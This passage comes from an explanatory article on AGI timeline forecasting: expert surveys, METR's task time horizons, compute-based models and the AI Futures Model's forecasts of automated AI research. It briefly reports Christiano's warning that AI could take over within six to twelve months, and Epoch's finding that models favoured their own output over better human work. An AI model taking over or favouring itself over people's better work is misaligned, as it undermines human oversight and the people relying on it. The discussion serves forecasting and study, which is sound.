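| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 5, 20 and 50 years | 40, 70 and 100 years |
| Chance within 10 and 20 years | 10% and 30% | 0% and 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years when researchers were asked for years, and 40 when they were asked for probabilities. The fitted and averaged curves show the same doubling, from 17 years to 34. The difference also appears for single occupations. Researchers asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Of those asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

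Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Their 2047 date is a compromise between two quite different answers. The answers may differ because asking for the year with a 90% chance implies that such a year exists, while a person asked for probabilities can answer 0% all three times. The shift towards earlier dates appears with either form, since even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

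Outside these surveys, forecasters choose their own format. Shane Legg gave a probability for a set date, and LEAP's experts gave years. If the effect applies to these forecasts too, it makes Legg's look later and LEAP's look earlier than they would in a common format, so the difference in format cannot explain the gap between them.

Wording can matter far more when people have little feel for the quantity. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so wording may affect their answers less.

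### Reanalysing the same answers

An analyst also has to decide how to combine the answers. Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data to find out which of these decisions matter. His preferred analysis pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, uses the median respondent at each date instead of the average, and replaces the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
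|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's own table has 2110 for the FAOL median, but the text beside it agrees with Grace and colleagues on 2116.)

The choice of curve barely affects these dates, although the gamma distribution often fits individual respondents' answers badly. It has only two parameters, so it can't always match the three points each respondent gave. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. But the combined result changed little when he used curves that match all three points exactly, or when he kept the gamma distribution and changed how he measured the fitting error. He suggests this may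 be because most of the fits were acceptable.

The choice between averaging researchers' answers and taking the median greatly affects the result. Suppose three researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The average is 35% and the median is 10%. If their figures for 2150 are 10%, 95% and 100%, the average is 68% and the median is 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so it makes the group look more certain about when the change will come. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four individual occupations.

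The survey's FAOL answers are hard to summarize with either method. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents gave probabilities near 0% and many others gave probabilities near 100%. An average falls between the two groups, where there are few answers, and a median can jump from one group to the other when a small number of respondents change their minds. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He says he chose it for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability at each date or the middle date at each probability.

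Adamczewski's other influential choice is to pool the answers about tasks (HLMI) with those about occupations (FAOL), and he is moderately confident in it. If HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question, it makes sense to combine them, just as Grace and colleagues combine answers from people who supplied years and people who supplied probabilities. But if respondents understood them as different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" in that case. He pools the answers anyway because he expects a single headline number to spread whatever the authors do.

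He checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey, and the results support his point. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), an early summary of the previous survey, also leads with the HLMI date and admits to "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers. People who cite only 2047 are giving the earlier of two dates, often without knowing that the other exists.

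Adamczewski would rather drop the single year and say that researchers think full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. He also wants charts to show how much the respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Earlier charts had a narrow shaded band around the average curve, which showed how precisely the survey had measured the average. A casual reader could easily have mistaken the narrow band for agreement among respondents.

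### Forecasting what a panel will say

To get around the problem of definitions, LEAP's organisers ask panelists to forecast the panel's own later judgement, so nobody has to write a test for AGI that will still make sense decades from now. This avoids oddities like the model car in the Metaculus question, but it makes the forecast about people's opinions.

A dispute over this broke out in November 2025, soon after the Forecasting Research Institute published its launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average estimate for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as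 a 23% chance that it would happen.

The pseudonymous writer titotal and others objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it came and 17% to choose "rapid" even if progress were slower. The expected share is then 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17%, or about 23%. Another expert might reach 23% by giving rapid progress a 23% chance and expecting the whole panel to agree on whether it happened, and readers cannot tell from the published number which of these the experts meant.

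Panelists also only had to pick the scenario that was the closest match. A panelist could choose "rapid" in 2030 without believing that AI had cured any cancers, if the slower scenarios fitted worse.

The institute accepted the point and changed its wording, though the data stayed the same. A comment under *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits titotal with an important role and quotes the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panelists "will say" the rapid scenario is closest. Some panelists may have ignored the unusual framing and given their own probability of rapid progress. The original report was roughly right about any who did, but it's impossible to tell from the answers how many there were.

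The AGI question from spring 2026 does not have this flaw, because panelists gave the probability of a majority rather than the expected share of votes. But they were still forecasting a vote, which could come later than AGI itself if panelists take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or earlier if an impressive product wins them over too soon. In its own heading, the institute reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without mentioning the vote or the condition attached to the date.

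### From a conditional date to an ordinary one

The experts' median of 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports it, depends on the panel agreeing before 2100, which they think 80% likely. The overall chance by a given year is therefore:

$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

Calculated this way, the experts' answers give a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50) and a 60% chance by 2065, so the ordinary median falls between those years. If the probability rises in a straight line, it reaches 50% halfway between them, in the middle of 2057.

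The straight line is a simplification. The experts' conditional dates are closer together before 2050 than after it, which suggests that the curve is already flattening. A lognormal curve starting in 2026, which flattens in this way, gives about 2056. The choice of curve makes little difference here, as in Adamczewski's reanalysis.

The 80% chance the experts gave to agreement before 2100 matters more. If they had said 90% and kept the same conditional dates, the median would fall around 2053. If they had said less than 50%, there would be no median this century, even though the conditional median would still be 2050. Two groups can therefore publish the same conditional date while disagreeing widely about how likely AGI is.

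All of this treats the panel as if it were one person with the median answer to every question. Suppose a panel has only three members:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Bruno | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Chloe | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 27%. The shortcut fails because Ada is sure that AGI will come but expects it late, while Chloe thinks it will come soon or not at all. If the panelists who were surest about AGI also expected it soonest, the shortcut would give the right answer. Chloe's view is reasonable; someone might hold it because they think progress depends on rapid growth in computing power that cannot last. An exact figure for LEAP would require multiplying each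 panelist's own answers before taking the median.

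## How do forecasting models turn trends into dates?

To forecast when AGI will arrive, a modeller picks a quantity that has been growing steadily, estimates how much of it AGI would require, and calculates when the trend will reach that amount. This makes the reasoning behind the date explicit, whereas surveys and panels collect people's dates however they reached them. Readers who disagree with a model's date can change the assumption they reject, which they can't do with the median answer to a survey. The required amount is the hardest part to estimate, because no one has built an AGI and measured what it took.

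### Biological anchors

The most influential forecasting model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer could afford that much. It measured progress by computation, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. No transformative AI existed to measure, so Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, started the estimates from biology.

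The simplest of these "anchors" is a single human lifetime. Cotra's central estimate was that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so learning what an adult knows takes around 10²⁴ operations. The most demanding anchor is evolution, which took roughly 10⁴¹ operations, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Most of the anchors in between are based on how much practice a neural network comparable to the brain would need. That amount is far higher if it takes months to find out whether each attempt at a task worked.

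The highest anchor is 17 powers of ten above the lowest, so Cotra gave each anchor a weight. The weights added up to 90%, according to Epoch AI's summary of the method. The other 10% covered the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

Cotra then projected what a developer could afford. This depends on how much money the developer will spend on one model, how many operations a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms turn operations into ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Cotra counted better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the operations, a developer's "effective compute" doubles even though its computers are the same. The chance of transformative AI by year *t* is then:

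$$P(\text{by year } t)=\sum_{i} w_i \, P\bigl(R_i \le C(t)\bigr)$$

Here *w* is the weight on each anchor, *R* is the uncertain amount of computation it requires, and *C(t)* is the effective compute a developer can afford that year. The median was 2050.

That date is very sensitive to the growth rate of *C*. Suppose the requirement is a million times what anyone can afford today. The wait is 18 years if effective compute grows tenfold every three years, but only six if it grows tenfold every year.

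Forecasts of this kind seem to have gone wrong in their growth rates. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, later built a model that set the training requirement the same way as Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. With his original settings, it gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms then both improved faster than expected, and the same model with the newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

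The review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive the AI boom, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. It says that only people who expect the current approach to AI to fail still give dates beyond the 2040s. That overstates the agreement, since LEAP's median expert gave 2050 in spring 2026, even assuming AGI comes this century.

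Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews a dispute in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, made a more basic objection. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on its algorithm, and that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the brain's computation is a poor guide to how much an AI needs. Correcting the growth rates doesn't answer this objection, because the corrected dates still depend on the anchors. By 2025, though, AI systems could do enough real work for forecasters to extrapolate their abilities directly, without estimating the brain's computation.

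### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has become the usual starting point for such extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the difficulty is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time *h*:

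$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 H-\log_2 h)}}$$

The constant *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *h* equals *H*, the chance of success is 50%, so *H* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to be how long the AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Even among tasks about as long as an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

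METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) repeats METR's original estimate that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time was the same, at 196 days.

The best models then became too capable for the test to measure well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had only guesses at how long many of those would take a human. In May, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

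In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from new, harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and were getting better at work that is hard to score.

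### From a time horizon to a date

If the doubling time *d* stays constant, the wait until the horizon reaches a target is:

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{current}}\right)$$

A target of 2,000 hours, about one working year, is 74 times 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings away. Counting from November 2026, reaching it would take about 22 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or about 43 months at the seven-month pace that METR reported in 2025.

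| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.5 | 34 months (autumn 2029) | 67 months (mid-2032) |

Growth since March 2025 gives a rough check on the 3.6-month doubling time. The longest horizon was about an hour then, so reaching 27 hours 20 months later took 4.8 doublings, or 4.2 months each. The two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so they needn't agree exactly. At 4.2 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working year in 26 months.

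Errors in the current horizon affect the forecast date less than errors in the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by only about four months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

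### Why no time horizon marks AGI

The target of 2,000 hours is an arbitrary round number that suggests a substantial piece of work, and reaching it marks no special change in an AI's abilities. Yet the choice of target affects the forecast date. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut his requirement for full automation of coding from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months on a plain exponential.

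METR also warns against using its time horizons to judge whether AI can do a job. The people it times know nothing about the project when they start, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours and an experienced employee much less. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests checked it.

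The forecast date also depends on the field of work. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If an AI's horizon in another field is a hundredth of its horizon in software, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years if both horizons grow at the current pace.

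Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with figures from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizons implied by METR's trend at 33 times what OpenAI found on its own research work and 41 times what Google found. These ratios are rough because the implied horizons are estimated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay the forecast by only about 18 months at the current pace. Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implies. If that is right, it matters more, because a longer doubling time delays every later date.

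### Is growth faster than exponential?

Some forecasters reject an exponential curve because it never reaches infinity. The AI Futures Project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, at which point the horizon has no upper limit. On this argument, each doubling must at some stage start to take less time than the last.

Past data don't clearly show that growth is faster than exponential. When METR compared curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Doubling times have since shortened, which could be the start of continuous acceleration or a single shift to a faster exponential. The speedup could also be temporary if it comes from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which would have to slow once it used a large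 share of the available computing power. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the trend's apparent speed may come from models crossing the easier range, but they passed it long ago, so this can't explain fast growth at horizons of many hours.

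A small amount of acceleration makes a large difference. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time. The wait for *n* doublings is:

$$t_n = 3.6 \times \frac{1-0.9^{\,n}}{1-0.9}$$

The working-year target is now about 17 months away instead of 22. As *n* grows without limit, the wait approaches 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in late 2029.

### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

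One of the models behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had a version with this kind of curve. In June 2025, titotal, who later objected to LEAP's wording, published a long critique of the model.

The main complaint was that the forecast depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. In the example above, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months whatever it is today. If the best AI could manage only one-second tasks today and everything else stayed the same, it would reach a horizon of a working year in about 33 months, just 15 months later than an AI that starts at 27 hours. Such a small difference between two very different starting points means that the data have little effect on the forecast. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted METR's past measurements badly, that the reasons for choosing it were weak, and that readers would think the simulations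 were more rigorous than they were.

Eli Lifland, who replied for the authors, acknowledged and corrected some of the errors. He defended the accelerating curve as plausible, for reasons like the one about tasks of every length, and argued that an imperfect explicit model is better than none. The authors' forecasts had never come from the model alone. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had found yet.

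In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model, and its median date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The project attributes the change more to improvements in the model than to new evidence, mainly because it had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before AI could fully automate coding. This largely supports titotal, because it means the old model's structure had been determining its dates. Users of the new model who don't believe in acceleration can choose an exponential curve or a slower one.

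### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, is still built on effective compute and, in its first version, on METR's time horizon. Like the old model, but in more detail, it includes a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, so progress speeds up. But computing power, staff and investment can't keep growing at their present rates forever, which slows progress down. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities produces a set of dates.

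It passes through two main milestones before it gets to AI that can do everything:

- **Automated Coder:** AI that can replace all of a company's human programmers.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that can also replace the people who decide what to research, and so automates AI research completely.

The second milestone depends on "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder can carry out experiments quickly, but each one uses some of a company's limited computing power. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment. The length of the second stage therefore depends on how good AI's taste already is when coding is automated, how fast it improves, and how soon a shortage of computing power slows the work.

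After that, AI does the research without people. Good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even without more computers. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives. Both outcomes occur in the simulations. In December, Lifland's version of the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, which he raised to 30% to account for factors the model leaves out.

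The authors have updated their dates three times since then:

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder: late 2029 | Automated Coder: 2032 | New treatment of how AI speeds up research |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 | Automated Coder: mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; Kokotajlo's lower target |
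| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 | Automated Coder: January 2030 | Small changes, with two new methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: 2027 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic |

### A second way to date the Automated Coder

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that it is unclear which finite horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and say that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

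The simple version of the uplift method uses nearly the same formula as the time horizon. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the amount above 1. If the uplift is *u* now and an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*:

$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The fraction is (20 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 19. Growth by a factor of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

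Using uplift instead of time horizon is an improvement because it's easier to say what level of uplift would amount to full automation. But nobody knows today's uplift very well. METR's experiments found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an April survey, but people probably overestimate how much a tool helps them. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, the forecast is May 2029 if current uplift is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

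Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence because the methods are not independent. All three set the starting requirement for the same larger model, and the same few people chose the uncertain values.

### How METR's estimate moved the authors to 2027

Three months later, evidence from Anthropic superseded all of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR collected it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

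METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches treating the acceleration as a multiplier (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

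This was a long way outside what they had expected. Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave a chance of less than 4% that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November. They responded by trying several methods, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
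| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution. When fewer than one in 25 of a model's simulations match reality, those few may be right, or the model may have a flaw that affects them all. The authors examined several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion, and they call the analysis highly preliminary. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The simpler methods don't depend on the full model, and all but one still give 2027.

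All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland and colleagues also call on companies and governments to pause development across the industry, which would make that assumption false.

### What a doubling of progress implies

Cotra thinks METR's finding is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted material.

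Overall progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which AI research doesn't speed up. To double the total, improvements in algorithms must therefore come more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates two to three times. Those improvements need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour:

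$$\text{speed-up in algorithms}=\sqrt{\text{speed-up in labour}}$$

If the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, making research two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12, though Cotra says that substantially higher or lower figures are plausible. The square root is a simplifying assumption. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller speed-up of researchers would explain the same doubling.

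Cotra, whose 2020 model had a median of 2050, now writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but is more cautious about the compounding. Whether progress keeps accelerating after full automation depends on whether extra labour still helps once computing power for experiments becomes scarce. A doubling of progress without such a shortage rules out the view that a shortage would prevent any large speed-up, but it doesn't rule out a shortage later on, which Davidson always found more plausible.

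### How much of the evidence is public

Lifland and colleagues say that METR's assessment influenced their new dates more than any other source, but outsiders can check very little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra points out that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast within a week of the assessment. They warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

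The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, AI alone would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast, not 1.7 times. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

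## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

Forecasters would still give different dates for AGI even with better models and clearer definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI. The researchers attribute this to disputes over whether present methods can produce general capability, how quickly capable AI will spread through the economy, and whether AI will sharply speed up AI research. Forecasters also have money and reputations at stake, and their forecasts can affect what happens.

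### Can present methods produce general capability?

The best evidence that current methods can lead to AGI is the scaling laws. As developers train a model with more data and computation, each doubling of computation cuts its error at predicting text by about the same fraction. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no principled reason for it to stop at a particular size. The resulting models write software, solve mathematics problems and answer medical questions, although nobody designed a separate system for each. Forecasters who find this persuasive tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. They think more scale and modest improvements, such as letting models use tools, will close the remaining gaps.

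Doubters reply that a model can keep getting better at predicting text without gaining the abilities it lacks. Sarma and colleagues cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who argues that language models cannot reach human level because they have no model of how the world works and cannot plan. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they produce fluent language from patterns in their training data without understanding it. Training data may also run short. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Some doubters also say that current AI cannot make the conceptual leaps needed to invent a better design, so people would have to invent that design first.

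Many researchers share these doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. These doubts don't necessarily imply late dates. Companies also keep changing how they train models, so a researcher could doubt scaling and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2030. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. Even a decade would be far earlier than the LEAP experts' median.

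Progress in 2026 has weakened some of the doubts. METR's time horizons grew faster than before, at the time when the shortage of text was expected to begin. The evidence against the claim about conceptual leaps is stronger. In September, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, but OpenAI denies seeing that work. A year before the report, a quarter of LEAP's experts had put the chance of AI solving any Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 30% or less.

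There are still reasons to doubt AI models' judgement and the benchmarks used to measure their abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

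OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of Epoch's standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores would miss this large difference in how useful the models are. However, Epoch's standard is demanding, and 82% is not obviously far from it.

Sarma and colleagues think the most informative evidence will come from models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect these models to do better on benchmarks but disagree about whether the improvement will carry over to unfamiliar problems, especially long ones that require reasoning about causes.

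### How quickly will capable AI spread?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think its effects could be very large but will take decades, because people and institutions change slowly no matter what laboratories achieve. Companies must reorganise their work, regulators must approve products, courts must decide who is liable for mistakes, and someone must build the robots and factories. Workers and voters may also resist.

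People who expect AI to spread quickly say that competition will force companies to adopt it. They also say that a capable enough system, unlike electricity, could help to deploy itself by learning a company's habits on the job.

Sarma and colleagues review studies that found different effects of AI on work. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, though the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

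All this evidence concerns much weaker systems than those of late 2026. METR's later experiments found a small speed-up, which weakens the doubt about whether the tools help programmers at all. The doubt about the wider economy is harder to test. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before the gains appear in statistics. A lack of measurable gains could therefore mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that a very large change is in its early stages.

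This dispute affects forecasts of deployment and societal change, but not forecasts of capability.

### Will AI sharply speed up AI research?

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it, but they measure its speed in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if going from human-level to superintelligent AI takes decades or centuries, and fast if it takes minutes or days. In 2018, Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even his slow takeoff would bring faster growth in world output than any in history.

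Christiano argued that progress would be continuous. He expected AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, so people would have some warning. Others, following the mathematician I. J. Good, expect a feedback loop to produce years of progress in months, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. A third group expects a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence, because good ideas get harder to find or experiments need hardware that AI can't quickly supply.

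Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues warned that automating more research might only sustain the existing pace of progress. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, has weakened that doubt. The finding fits Christiano's account of continuous progress, since a moderate speed-up came before any dramatic one. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so the public has less detailed warning than Christiano's argument might suggest. Continuous progress also doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive late, and Christiano himself recently warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months.

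In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out where experts and superforecasters disagree on this question. They asked eight people with experience in machine learning or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, about a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

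| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
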